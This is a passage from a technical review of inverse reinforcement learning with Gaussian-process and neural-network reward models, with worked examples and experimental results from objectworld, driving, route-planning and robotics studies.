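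A further penalty, the sum of log(λₖ + 1) over the features, favors solutions that rely on few of them. A weight of 25 on one feature gives a penalty of 3.3, while 12.5 on each of two features gives 5.2. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, a 2025 review, describes the more common choice of an l₁ penalty, which is proportional to the size of the parameters. The logarithmic penalty increases much less when an important feature gets a large weight. Raising the weight from 1 to 25 adds 2.6, compared with 24 under an l₁ penalty.

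### Sharp edges

The basic kernel suits rewards that change smoothly, but many rewards change abruptly. For example, a fine for speeding may apply in full within three car lengths of the police and not at all beyond that. A small weight on the distance feature would blur this cutoff, while a large one would separate all distances from one another, so the method would have to learn the rewards at 8 and 9 car lengths independently.

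For such cases, Levine and colleagues first pass each feature through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with a centre m and a width ℓ:

w(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m)/ℓ))

With m = 3 and ℓ = 0.2, distances of 4 and 10 become 0.993 and 1.000, while a distance of 2 becomes 0.007. If the feature weight is 25, the rewards at 4 and 10 now have a correlation of 0.999, and those at 2 and 4 have almost none. The method learns the centres and widths along with its other parameters. Transforming the distances is more flexible than fitting a sigmoid to the reward itself, because the reward can still vary in any way close to the centre.

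The warped kernel makes the optimisation harder. Suppose the true edge is at 3, but the optimiser has moved the centre to 6 and narrowed the sigmoid. Moving the centre slightly then barely changes the sigmoid's values at the distances in the data, so the gradient with respect to m is close to zero and the search stops in the wrong place. Learning the kernel parameters generally gives GPIRL's objective several local optima, even with the basic kernel. Levine and colleagues therefore restarted the optimisation from random values, and found that with the warped kernel they needed these restarts to reach a good optimum consistently. They expected more complex kernels to need better optimisers.

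### The cost of inducing points

The obvious choice of inducing points, the feature values of all the states, is slow because the program must rebuild and invert K(u,u) at every step, and inversion time grows with the cube of the number of points. On a map with 1,024 cells, using 100 inducing points instead of 1,024 makes the inversion about a thousand times faster. The remaining work of spreading the reward over the map grows only linearly with the number of states.

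In principle, a reward with two constant regions needs only two well-placed points. But the regions aren't known in advance, so the points have to cover the feature space reasonably well. Levine and colleagues used every state on the demonstrated paths and added random states up to a chosen number. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, stresses that the choice of points affects both how much computation is needed and whether the model can represent the true reward. Later GP methods often learn the points' positions instead of fixing them in advance.

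Inducing points don't remove the need to solve the MDP again at every step, which is the other large computation. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, avoid this computation by putting the GP on a different function, f(s) = r(s) + γV(s). In their convention, the reward for an action is the reward of the state it leads to, so the Q-value of an action is the average of f over the possible next states. The Q-values give V, and the reward is r(s) = f(s) − γV(s). Any f is consistent with Bellman's equation for some reward, so the program can adjust f directly without solving the MDP.

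On a grid with 9,025 states, one step took 12 seconds with this method and 20,942 seconds with standard maximum entropy IRL. Differences between the implementations explain some of the gap, but surely not most of it. The version with a neural network instead of a GP took 3 seconds, because it has no matrix to invert.

Li and Burdick's method is fast, but it needs features that distinguish states with equal rewards and different values. For example, the two dry cells in the top row of the yard have the same reward but values of 8.1 and 9, because a state's value also depends on where it lies. A GP given only the mud feature would wrongly assign them the same f. The method also assumes that the dynamics stay the same. Li and Burdick found that the GP version's results depended on the inducing points, and they knew of no general rule for choosing them. When they then analysed the movements of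 patients with spinal cord injuries, a problem with 80,000 states, they used only the neural network.

### Objectworld

Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL mainly on objectworld, the grid of coloured objects also used to test FIRL and Choi and Kim's method. Their grid was 32 × 32, and the agent could move in any of four directions or stay put. Each action had a 30 per cent chance of moving the agent in a different random direction. Every object had an inner and an outer colour. The reward depended on two of the outer colours, in the same pattern as in Choi and Kim's test, and all other colours were distractors.

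The methods received the distance from each cell to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour, either as a number or as yes/no thresholds. Two colours give four distances, or 128 thresholds. Twelve colours give 24 distances, only two of which affect the reward. GPIRL used the warped kernel for the continuous distances. FIRL needs yes/no features, so it was tested only with the thresholds.

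The demonstrations were paths of eight steps sampled from a soft-optimal policy. The experimenters varied their number from 4 to 128, and scored each learned reward on the original map and the four transfer maps. (The poster on which Levine and colleagues presented the work gives ten transfer maps.)

With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL's reward consistently produced behaviour as good as the true reward's. Sixteen paths contain 128 steps, so they cover at most about an eighth of the map. With 32 demonstrations, GPIRL performed equally well as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12. Maximum entropy IRL with a linear reward and FIRL both improved with more data but remained behind. Adding a prior that favours few features improved maximum entropy IRL, but it still could not express the reward. The linear methods did even worse with continuous distances, where even a simple threshold is nonlinear.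 Levine and colleagues also tried Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, maximum margin planning, MMPBoost and LEARCH, but none matched the methods above.

The synthetic demonstrator in these tests behaved exactly as GPIRL assumes. This probably helped GPIRL against FIRL, which treats every action as optimal, but not against maximum entropy IRL, which models the demonstrator the same way GPIRL does. GPIRL's advantage over maximum entropy IRL must therefore come from its reward model.

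### Highway driving

The second test was a three-lane highway on which all other vehicles move at one constant speed. Each is either a car or a motorcycle, and either civilian or police. The agent can change lanes and drive at up to four times the speed of traffic. The features are the agent's speed, its lane, and the distances to the nearest vehicle of each type ahead and behind in each lane. The demonstrator drives as fast as possible but avoids exceeding twice the speed of traffic within two car lengths of the police.

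With synthetic demonstrations and yes/no features, GPIRL did only modestly better than the older methods on the highway used for the demonstrations, but much better on new highways. The older methods had learned rewards that produced sensible driving on the original road but depended on the wrong features, just as the additive reward on the ring road gave a bonus for being near the police.

Levine and colleagues then had a person drive in the simulator while trying to follow the police rule. Because they had set the rule, they had a true reward to compare against. GPIRL recovered it more accurately than the other methods, and its scores were similar to those with synthetic driving. They took this similarity as a sign that the soft-optimal model describes human mistakes reasonably well. The test used at most 16 demonstrations of one simple task, so it is weak evidence about people's mistakes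 in general.

They also said they deliberately chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards. They expected maximum entropy IRL to do about as well as GPIRL when good features are already known and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Levine and Koltun's follow-up, *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012), supports this expectation. It used both kinds of reward in problems with continuous states and actions. The linear reward needed fewer examples when suitable features were available, but the GP reward could work with much less expressive features. So the experiments support GPIRL when the designer has a list of possibly relevant measurements and does not know how they combine.

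### A convex version with preference graphs

Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, wanted a problem without local optima. They began with a known policy and kept Ng and Russell's linear constraints, which state that each demonstrated action is at least as good as the others. In place of the preference for a large gap, they chose the most probable reward under a Gaussian prior with mean μ and covariance Σ:

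minimise ½(r − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r − μ), subject to the constraints

This is a convex quadratic programme, so every local optimum is a global one. Suppose the demonstrator chooses state A over state B, but our prior guess was 0 for A and 1 for B, with equal and independent uncertainty. The closest reward that satisfies the constraint is 0.5 for each, which makes the demonstrated choice optimal only by a tie. The programme is of little use without an informative prior mean. If the mean is zero, shrinking any valid reward towards zero always improves the objective.

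For incomplete and inconsistent demonstrations, Qiao and Beling use a separate GP for each action's reward and summarise the observations at each state in a preference graph. The graph has two layers: the actions that the demonstrator took are at the top, and the others at the bottom. Each arrow from a top action a to a bottom action b contributes the probability

Φ((Q(a) − Q(b)) / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and σ is a noise level. This probability is 0.5 if the two Q-values are equal and approaches 1 as a becomes clearly better. Two actions in the top layer contribute exp(−½(Q(a) − Q(b))²), which is largest when they are equally good.

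The Q-values are linear in the reward because the method takes the demonstrator's policy as given and restricts the calculation to the observed states. With fixed kernel parameters, finding the most probable reward is therefore again a convex problem. GPIRL lacks this property because its policy changes with the reward. However, the graph records which actions the demonstrator took but not how often. At the start of the yard, the robot went up eight times and right twice. If both actions go in the top layer, the method favors rewards that make them equally good, just as it would if the robot had taken each action five times.

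Qiao and Beling tested the method on small grids with obstacles, where a move succeeded 65 per cent of the time. After learning from a few trajectories, it reached the goal in new problems more often than Ng and Russell's linear method, especially with little data, and its success rate varied less. In a second test, an underpowered car had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The method was given behaviour in only half of the states, 60 out of 120 in one case, and predicted the rewards in the rest. A solver using these rewards got the car out about as quickly as one using the true reward.

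They also timed a solver on the learned rewards. On a 30 × 30 grid, it took 35 seconds with the GP reward, 64 with the quadratic programme's and 75 with the linear method's. They suspected that their rewards give the solver extra guidance along the way. If so, the learned reward contains information about the route as well as the goal, which helps in the same grid but might mislead the solver in a different one. The experiments do not include maximum entropy IRL or Levine and colleagues' method, so they do not show how the convexity affects accuracy.

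### Deep Gaussian processes

A kernel on the original features assumes that states with similar features have similar rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) includes a test called binary world, where this assumption fails badly. Each cell of a grid is randomly red or blue, and a state's nine features are the colours of the cells in the surrounding 3 × 3 block. The reward is 1 if exactly four of the nine are blue, −1 if five are, and 0 otherwise.

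Changing one cell from red to blue can turn a reward of 1 into −1, yet with a weight of 1 on each feature, the blocks before and after the change have a correlation of 0.61. Two blocks with four blue cells each, in entirely different positions, have the same reward, but their correlation is only 0.02 because they differ in eight cells. Adjusting the feature weights cannot fix this mismatch, because all nine features matter equally. The number of blue cells would be an ideal feature, but it is not one of the nine.

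Jin and colleagues add a layer that can learn such a feature. One set of GPs maps the original features to a few hidden ones, and another GP maps the hidden features to the reward. States that are far apart in the original features can then be close together in the hidden ones. The model uses the same maximum entropy likelihood for the demonstrations as GPIRL.

Training is harder because the ideal objective averages over all the hidden functions, and this integral is intractable. Jin and colleagues instead use variational inference, which maximises a lower bound on the objective. The bound adds the log-likelihood of the demonstrations to the GP log-probability of the second layer's inducing rewards. It subtracts one penalty for moving the first layer's inducing values away from their prior and another for the remaining uncertainty in the hidden features. These penalties make the extra layer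 less likely to fit noise. With K inducing points and n states, computation grows with nK² instead of n³.

In binary world, both GPIRL and the deep GP did well on the map that supplied the demonstrations, but the deep GP did significantly better on new maps. There are only 512 possible blocks, so a GP can do well on a map by learning the rewards of the blocks in the demonstrations. A new map contains other blocks, and a model that has learned something like the count can better predict their rewards. When Jin and colleagues plotted two of the hidden features, the states clustered by reward, whereas in the original features they were thoroughly mixed.

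The deep GP also had lower expected value differences than GPIRL in objectworld, on both old and new maps, and it sped near the police least often on the highway. The objectworld result is a little surprising, since Levine and colleagues had found that GPIRL matched the true reward with 16 or more demonstrations. The two tests used different reward rules, and Jin and colleagues ran the older methods with Levine and colleagues' published code. Binary world is clearer evidence for the second layer, because we can see exactly why a single kernel should fail there. A neural network also learns its own features, but Jin and colleagues expected deep GPs to need less data.

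### Learning from bad demonstrations

A good driver rarely heads for the edge of the road, so demonstrations of good driving contain little information about how bad the edge is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Choi and Oh, 2016) also learns from demonstrations of what not to do. Each demonstrator has a known proficiency l between −1 and +1, where +1 is an expert and −1 is someone who pursues the exact opposite of the expert's reward.

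The method multiplies GPIRL's kernel by cos((π/2)|l − l′|), where l and l′ are the proficiencies of two demonstrators. The factor is 1 for two experts and −1 for an expert and a fully negative demonstrator. If the expert's reward at a state is 2, the negative demonstrator's is −2, so the estimate of the expert's reward there falls when the negative demonstrator heads for that state. For an expert and a demonstrator of proficiency 0, the factor is 0. The model predicts random behaviour from this demonstrator, whose demonstrations don't affect the estimate of the expert's reward. At a proficiency of 0.5, the factor with an expert is 0.71. This demonstrator has the same preferences as the expert, but the soft-optimal model predicts more mistakes because the rewards are smaller.

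Lee and colleagues tested several methods on a 32 × 32 objectworld with two colours and yes/no features. These are the average expected value differences over eight runs. The percentages are the share of demonstrations that were negative. The other methods received the same total number of demonstrations, all positive.

| Demonstrations | 10 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
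| Leveraged GP, 10% | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Leveraged GP, 30% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Leveraged GP, 50% | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| GPIRL | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Choi and Kim's method | 10.76 | 9.99 | 9.74 | 10.19 | 10.17 | 10.27 |
| Linear maximum entropy IRL | 18.33 | 15.68 | 14.29 | 13.79 | 13.50 | 13.70 |

With 30 per cent negative demonstrations, the leveraged GP reached 0.12 from 160 demonstrations, while GPIRL reached only 0.17 from 320. The 50 per cent mixture was worse than GPIRL at 10, 80, 160 and 640 demonstrations, and the 10 per cent mixture was slightly worse at 640. The figures also fluctuate from column to column, so negative examples seem to help, but only slightly and depending on the mixture. The benefit is far smaller than the gap between either GP method and the linear one.

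The table is also useful because a different group tested GPIRL. The result for Choi and Kim's method is odd, because the method does not improve between 10 and 640 demonstrations, even though it can represent this reward exactly and recovered both of the reward's conditions in Choi and Kim's own test. The cause may be the sampler or its settings rather than the reward model, so I would not conclude from this row that GPs are fifty times better than conjunctions.

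The negative demonstrations in this experiment came from a policy that was soft-optimal for the inverted reward, which is the ideal case for the model. In practice, bad demonstrations are usually failed attempts. A learner driver who hits the kerb was mostly trying to do the right things, and a proficiency of −1 would lead the method to penalise those too. Lee and colleagues recognise the difference between failing and demonstrating what not to do, but their method still needs someone to supply the right proficiency for every demonstrator.

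### Work in 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers keep the kernel but drop the probability distribution over reward functions. The mean of a GP is a weighted sum of kernel functions, one centred on each inducing point. All such sums, together with their limits, form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and the quadratic penalty uᵀK⁻¹u in GPIRL is the squared norm of the reward function in that space. A method can therefore search the RKHS directly for a reward function.

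*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) does this for very large populations in which each agent responds to the distribution of all the others, as drivers respond to traffic. The reward depends on the agent's state, its action and that distribution, so suitable features would be hard to list by hand. The method matches feature expectations as Ziebart and colleagues did, but allows infinitely many features. It assumes that the true reward lies in the space defined by the chosen kernel, so the choice of kernel still matters. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) had already applied kernels to these problems.

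*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) keeps the GP but fits the reward to different data, a simulated person's answers to questions about which of the robot's behaviours is better. The best of three strategies for choosing questions needed an estimated 413 of them to bring the error in predicted preferences down to 10 per cent, against 958 for random questions. With that strategy, a linear reward levelled off above 10 per cent error, while the GP reward continued to improve. The simulated person's preferences were nonlinear, which gave the GP the same kind of advantage as in objectworld. It is still unknown whether the gap would be as large with real people's preferences.

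## Neural-network rewards trained by solving the decision problem

Like a deep GP, a neural network learns its own features, but its parts are simpler. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function, often max(0, x). The outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. Two units are enough to represent the reward of the driver who likes speed except near the police. The first computes max(0, fast), and the second computes max(0, fast + near − 1), which is 1 when both features are true and 0 otherwise. The reward is the first output minus twice the second.

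In practice, a program has to learn such weights from demonstrations. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) showed in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the likelihood used for linear maximum entropy IRL can train a network without modification. It is differentiable in the network's weights, so ordinary gradient-based training works without further approximation.

### One training step

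The weights θ affect the likelihood only through the rewards. The chain rule therefore splits the gradient into two factors for each state:

gradient = Σₛ (demonstrated visits to s − expected visits to s) × ∂r(s)/∂θ

The first factor comes from solving the MDP and is the same for any reward model, including GPIRL's. The second comes from backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the network, layer by layer. A designer can therefore change the network without changing the rest of the method. Wulfmeier and colleagues also add weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

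Take the ten trips across the yard, without discounting, and a network with a single hidden unit:

r = v × max(0, a × mud)

Suppose training starts at a = 1 and v = −0.5. The program first runs the network on every cell, which gives a reward of −0.5 in the two muddy cells and 0 elsewhere.

The program then runs soft value iteration. It sets the depot's value to 0 and all other values to −∞, then repeatedly applies the soft Bellman equations until the values stop changing. The top cells get a value of 0, the right muddy cell gets −0.5, and the middle muddy cell gets −0.5 + log(e⁰ + e^−0.5) = −0.03. From the start, the resulting policy goes up with probability 0.51 and right with probability 0.49. From the middle muddy cell, it goes up with probability 0.62.

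The program then places one trip at the start and spreads it over the yard according to these probabilities. The right muddy cell, for example, gets 0.49 × 0.38 = 0.19 visits.

| Cell | Reward | Demonstrated visits | Expected visits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 0.8 | 0.51 | +0.29 |
| Top middle | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | +0.09 |
| Middle mud | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.49 | −0.29 |
| Right mud | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.19 | −0.09 |

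The last column is the error signal for backpropagation. The derivative of the reward with respect to v is the hidden unit's output, which is 1 in mud and 0 elsewhere. The gradient for v is therefore −0.29 − 0.09 = −0.38. The derivative with respect to a is v in mud and 0 elsewhere, so the gradient for a is −0.5 × −0.38 = 0.19. A step of size 1 moves v to −0.88 and a to 1.19, and the reward for mud falls to −1.05. The expected number of muddy cells per trip drops from 0.68 to 0.41, closer to the demonstrated 0.3, and the average log-likelihood per trip rises from −0.83 to −0.70. The next iteration starts again from the first step.

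Without the hidden unit, the reward is w × mud, and its derivative with respect to w is the mud feature. The gradient is then 0.30 − 0.68 = −0.38, the demonstrated mud count minus the expected one. The same holds for any network that consists of a single linear output with no constant. Its derivative is the feature vector f(s), so the formula above reduces to the difference in feature counts, as in the linear method.

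The extra layer makes good weights harder to find. The linear problem is convex, at least with deterministic dynamics, so every starting point leads to equally good weights. But if the small network above started at a = −1, its hidden unit would output 0 in every cell. Both gradients would then be zero, and the network would never learn that mud is bad. A large network has many units, so it matters less if a few always output 0, but training can still reach different solutions from different starting weights.

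Wulfmeier and colleagues start from the exponential rule for paths, which holds only for deterministic dynamics (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). But their algorithm averages over possible next states, as the causal version does.

### Objectworld and Binaryworld

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared a network with two hidden layers against GPIRL, Choi and Kim's method and linear maximum entropy IRL. Their demonstrator followed the optimal policy but took 30 per cent of its actions at random. This is a fairer test than using a soft-optimal demonstrator, because random actions are as likely to be disastrous as harmless and none of the methods assumes such mistakes.

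On objectworld, GPIRL learned a good reward from a few demonstrations. The network needed more demonstrations to do as well, whether the features were continuous distances or yes/no thresholds. The linear method again did much worse.

The network did much better on Binaryworld, the test with red and blue cells that Wulfmeier and colleagues designed and that the deep-GP experiments also used. The reward is positive when exactly four of nine cells are blue and negative when exactly five are, and a smooth kernel is poorly suited to this rule.

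A block with four blue cells has a reward of 1, and nine other blocks differ from it in only one cell. Five of them have five blue cells and a reward of −1, and four have three blue cells and a reward of 0. The kernel rates these nine as the most similar to the original block, but none has a reward of 1. Given only these nine rewards, a GP with a weight of 1 on each feature would predict −0.77 for the original block. Raising every weight to 25 makes the blocks nearly independent, and the prediction becomes 0. The GP can then learn the rule only by learning each block's reward separately.

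A network can represent the rule with four hidden units. Let n be the sum of the nine inputs, with blue as 1 and red as 0. Then

r = max(0, n − 3) − 3 max(0, n − 4) + 3 max(0, n − 5) − max(0, n − 6)

equals 1 at n = 4, −1 at n = 5 and 0 for every other count. Each unit gives all nine cells the same weight, so whatever the network learns from one block applies to every other block with the same count.

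The results fit this explanation. GPIRL recovered the reward for some of the blocks in the demonstrations, but it was inaccurate for new ones and its reward map was too smooth. The network reconstructed the map accurately. Choi and Kim's method also did poorly. Wulfmeier and colleagues calculate that it would need 512 conjunctions, one per block. Listing only the blocks with nonzero rewards would take 252, still far more than the method could be expected to find.

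Binaryworld suits neural networks about as well as objectworld suits GPs, because a hidden unit works by adding up inputs and applying a threshold. Neither test shows which kind of reward people have.

### Learning from raw maps

The experiments so far used useful features computed in advance, such as the distance to the nearest object of each colour. Wulfmeier and colleagues also tried a convolutional network, which computes each cell's reward from a small window of surrounding cells and uses the same weights everywhere on the map. Its input recorded only which objects were in each cell. The network had five layers, and the first two used 3 × 3 windows.

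With enough demonstrations, this network approached the performance of the one with ready-made features. It could not be expected to do better, because the true rewards were defined in terms of those features. It needed more data because it had more weights to learn. Two layers of 3 × 3 windows cover only 5 × 5 cells, which is enough for Binaryworld but not for an objectworld rule that depends on objects three cells away. If the other layers covered single cells, the network can only have approximated that rule.

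### Networks compared with Gaussian processes

A neural network needs more data than a GP mostly because it makes weaker assumptions about the reward, so it has to learn more from the demonstrations. A GP assumes that the reward is smooth, which lets it fill the gaps between demonstrations. When that assumption is right, as on objectworld, a few demonstrations are enough.

A trained network usually needs less computation than a Gaussian process to predict the reward of a new state. GPIRL compares the state's features with those of every inducing point, which takes 24,000 comparisons with 24 features and 1,000 inducing points. A network with two hidden layers of 32 units needs about 1,800 multiplications, however many demonstrations it learned from. GPIRL also uses more inducing points as the number of demonstrations grows. Later GP methods can keep the number of inducing points fixed, but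 they still need many for a complicated reward.

One advantage of a GP is that its variance measures uncertainty and is large where the GP has little information. A plain network outputs one number for a state whether or not its training data included similar states. However, GPIRL loses much of this advantage because it uses only the GP's mean.

On objectworld with extra distractor colours, both models still performed well, but the network overfitted slightly more. Weight decay is less selective than GPIRL's separate feature weights. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggested adding dropout, which switches off random units during training.

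A network can also repeat the regression tree's mistake with the bin in the yard. Suppose the bin stands beside the right muddy cell, and the network has enough units to give that mud a different reward. Without weight decay, the best fit gives ordinary mud a reward of −2.08 and mud beside a bin a reward of 0, which reproduces the recorded 80, 10 and 10 per cent exactly. The average log-likelihood per trip improves only from −0.69 to −0.64, but the fitted reward now implies, on the evidence of a single trip, that mud beside bins is harmless. Although the soft-optimal model allows for mistakes, a flexible reward can still fit them as preferences.

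### Cost maps for urban driving

The first large application was to a converted golf cart that drove on footpaths and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes. Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016), in *Watch This*, recorded 13 people driving it over a year. They extracted over 25,000 trajectories, each about 15 metres long, from more than 120 km of driving. Laser scanners supplied a map of 100 × 100 cells around the vehicle, with each cell's mean height, variation in height and visibility. A convolutional network turned this map into a cost for every cell.

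If GPIRL used every cell on these trajectories as an inducing point, it would have about 1.5 million of them, and its kernel matrix would be far too large to invert. Wulfmeier and colleagues gave this as a reason for choosing a neural network.

They compared three networks with the hand-designed cost function that their vehicles already used. The pooling network summarises neighbouring cells, which helps where laser readings are sparse but blurs the positions of obstacles. The multi-scale network has one branch that summarises neighbouring cells and another that keeps the detail.

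| | Multi-scale | Standard | Pooling | Hand-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood of test paths | 65.4 | 69.4 | 69.7 | 78.1 |
| Distance between predicted and driven paths | 0.200 | 0.221 | 0.230 | 0.284 |
| Driven paths wrongly classed as impassable | 21% | 47% | 100% | 44% |

The last row depends on a cost threshold, which the researchers set so that no path from a set of artificial collisions counted as passable. With this strict threshold, only the multi-scale network was better than the hand-designed cost, and the pooling network was useless. All three networks predicted the drivers' paths better than the hand-designed cost did.

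Wulfmeier and colleagues then altered the data to simulate a tilt in one of the scanners. An error of only one degree can make distant flat ground look like an obstacle. With the tilt, the hand-designed cost rejected 97 per cent of the driven paths, and the multi-scale network rejected 53 per cent. The network could learn from the demonstrations that people drive through these phantom obstacles. It needs demonstrations with the same fault to learn this, so the result doesn't show that an already trained network would cope with a newly tilted scanner.

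The test trajectories were a random 5 per cent of the total, and trajectories in the data set partly overlapped. Many test paths therefore probably crossed ground that was also in the training data, so the figures are weaker evidence of how the network would perform in new cities. The learned costs also blurred the edges of obstacles, which good drivers rarely approach. Wulfmeier and colleagues proposed adding examples of collisions.

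### Routes in Google Maps

Most of the improvement in the Google Maps study mentioned at the start of the report came from something other than the neural network, although the study is often taken as the great success of IRL with neural networks. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) modelled the world's roads as an MDP with 200 million states. They first compared several rewards in nine metropolitan areas, including a linear reward, a neural network, and a reward with a separate weight for every edge in the road graph. The table gives the share of test drives whose route each model predicted exactly, for maximum entropy IRL and for the faster variant they developed.

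| Reward | Maximum entropy IRL | Faster variant |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 45.2% | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| One weight per edge | 49.2% | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus one weight per edge | 50.1% | 50.3% |

Travel time with hand-tuned penalties reached 42.7 per cent. The network alone improved on the linear reward by less than one percentage point, while the edge weights added about four. The edge weights also account for nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters, since the networks together have only 144,000.

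The network looks more useful when we score the probabilities as well as the single best route. Under maximum entropy IRL, it lowered the average negative log-likelihood from 4.4 to 3.7. Edge weights alone gave 26.7, and adding the network reduced this to 2.9. For a service that only has to show a good route, accuracy matters more than likelihood.

The map of Nottingham marked one road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed. The model learned an edge weight that gave that stretch a large positive reward, cancelling the penalty for private roads. This produces the right route, but the reward reflects the map error, not a preference for gates. Tran and colleagues warn that a flexible reward can similarly end up reflecting observation errors, unavailable alternatives and congestion. An edge weight also doesn't help on roads that aren't in the training data.

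For driving worldwide, the full model raised the share of exactly predicted routes from the hand-tuned baseline's 42.8 per cent to 49.6 per cent, which is the 16 per cent relative improvement. The 24 per cent figure is for mopeds and other two-wheelers in the nine areas only. Barnes and colleagues separated training and test trips by date, so both used the same roads. They trained a different model for each region, and these models did worse outside their own regions.

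The study also gives a practical reason to learn a reward instead of a policy. A driver's best turn depends on the destination, so a table of policies would grow with the square of the number of road segments. An edge's reward is the same for every destination, except at the destination itself. Google can therefore compute these rewards once, store them, and run a fast route-search algorithm for each request.

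*Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning* (2025) mentions an earlier application of deep IRL to delivery routes and notes that travel researchers have used the method mostly to improve predictions and much less to explain how people decide.

### Robots in 2025 and 2026

In *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Kathuria, Liu and colleagues trained a simulated robot to let a person pass through a narrow doorway. The network received an overhead image of the room and the recent movements of the robot and the person. They had only 15 demonstrations, so they made more by shifting the robot's starting position.

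Maximum entropy deep IRL succeeded in about 82 per cent of runs, with five runs in each of 13 new situations in the same room. A hand-written rule that made the robot back off after getting stuck did about as well. The learned reward map had isolated peaks where the robot could get trapped. Penalising large differences between neighbouring cells raised the success rate to about 92 per cent. This penalty supplies part of the smoothness that is built into a GP prior from the start.

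Demonstrations from a planner are easier to collect but less informative about people. Vijayakumar, Atmanand and Somayajula (2024), in *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel*, used 500 planned trajectories to train a network for docking a boat. They tested it on 50 trajectories and found that its predicted paths led sensibly towards empty berths, but they didn't report a comparison with another method.

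A larger test, with a full-size off-road vehicle, is less favourable to the network. In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) trained a cost map on about four hours of human driving. At each update, they used a sampling-based planner instead of soft value iteration to look for the best path under the current costs. The training signal was the difference between the planner's visits and the driver's. This is closer to LEARCH than to maximum entropy IRL, though the error still reaches the weights by backpropagation.

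Demonstrations alone were not enough to train their large network. At the first test site, its planned paths were an average distance of 1.77 from the driver's, on the same kind of measure as in Milton Keynes, while a small network reached 1.52. Training the large network to also fill in the parts of the map that the sensors had missed reduced its distance to 1.39. The number of demonstrations was the same, so the improvement came from learning a better description of the terrain.

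They also tried a hand-designed formula on the completed map and used IRL only to tune its coefficients. The tuned formula scored 1.46 at the first site and 1.40 at the second, where the network also scored 1.40. On a snowy 1.4 km course, the formula needed one safety-driver intervention and averaged 5.2 metres per second, while the network needed two and averaged 4.8.

Triest and colleagues' network outputs a probability distribution over costs for each cell, so the vehicle can plan with the average of the worst outcomes instead of the overall average. Planning this way, the vehicle steered round a group of traffic cones, which had not appeared in training, and finished with one intervention and no collisions, at 4.5 metres per second. One or two interventions per method are too few to establish which method is safest. The drive does suggest that a good formula with a few learned coefficients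 remains hard to improve on when engineers already know what makes terrain difficult.

### The cost of solving the problem at every step

Like the linear method and GPIRL, maximum entropy deep IRL solves the MDP again at every training step, which takes a lot of computation on large data sets. On a map of 10,000 cells with five actions, 100 sweeps of soft value iteration compute five million Q-values. One pass through 25,000 trajectories, each with its own map, therefore computes 125 billion. Route models also need a separate solution for each destination, which Tran and colleagues identify as a main obstacle to using them on large networks.

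Barnes and colleagues needed 1.4 years of GPU time on a large cluster to train their worldwide model. Their faster variant uses the soft policy for a fixed number of steps and then assumes that the driver takes the best remaining route, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds quickly. With ten soft steps, training was 70 per cent faster than with maximum entropy IRL, and the predictions were slightly more accurate. The researchers suspect that people do something similar, weighing the next few turns carefully and approximating the rest.

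Without discounting, the soft values may not exist. Suppose a junction has two loops that lead back to it, each with a cost of c. Every extra lap doubles the number of possible paths and multiplies the weight of each by e^−c. The total is finite only if 2e^−c is less than 1, so c must be greater than about 0.69. If the learned costs fall below that, the model predicts drivers will circle forever. Barnes and colleagues saw sudden jumps in the training loss when rewards approached zero, and proved that this was the cause. They controlled the problem with careful starting values and small steps.

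All of these calculations also require known dynamics and a manageable number of states. Roads and grid maps satisfy both conditions, because a right turn leads to a known street and even 200 million road segments fit on a cluster. A robot arm with seven joints, each divided into 20 positions, has 1.28 billion states before we include its speed or the object it is holding. No one has exact probabilities for what happens when it pushes a cup across a table, either. For such tasks, the expected visits have to be estimated from sampled behaviour.

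## Neural-network rewards trained from samples

With deterministic dynamics, the maximum entropy log-likelihood of a demonstrated trajectory τ is

log p(τ) = r(τ) − log Z, with Z = Σ exp r(τ′)

Here r(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory, and the sum covers every trajectory the demonstrator could have taken. Raising the reward of the demonstrations also raises Z, so the likelihood improves only if their reward rises more than that of the alternatives. Z has three terms in the yard example, but a robot arm that picks one of ten torques for each of seven joints, 20 times a second for five seconds, has 10^700 possible command sequences, and no one can compute in advance where each one leads.

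### Estimating the sum

Importance sampling replaces the full sum with an average over M trajectories drawn from some distribution q:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp r(τⱼ) / q(τⱼ)

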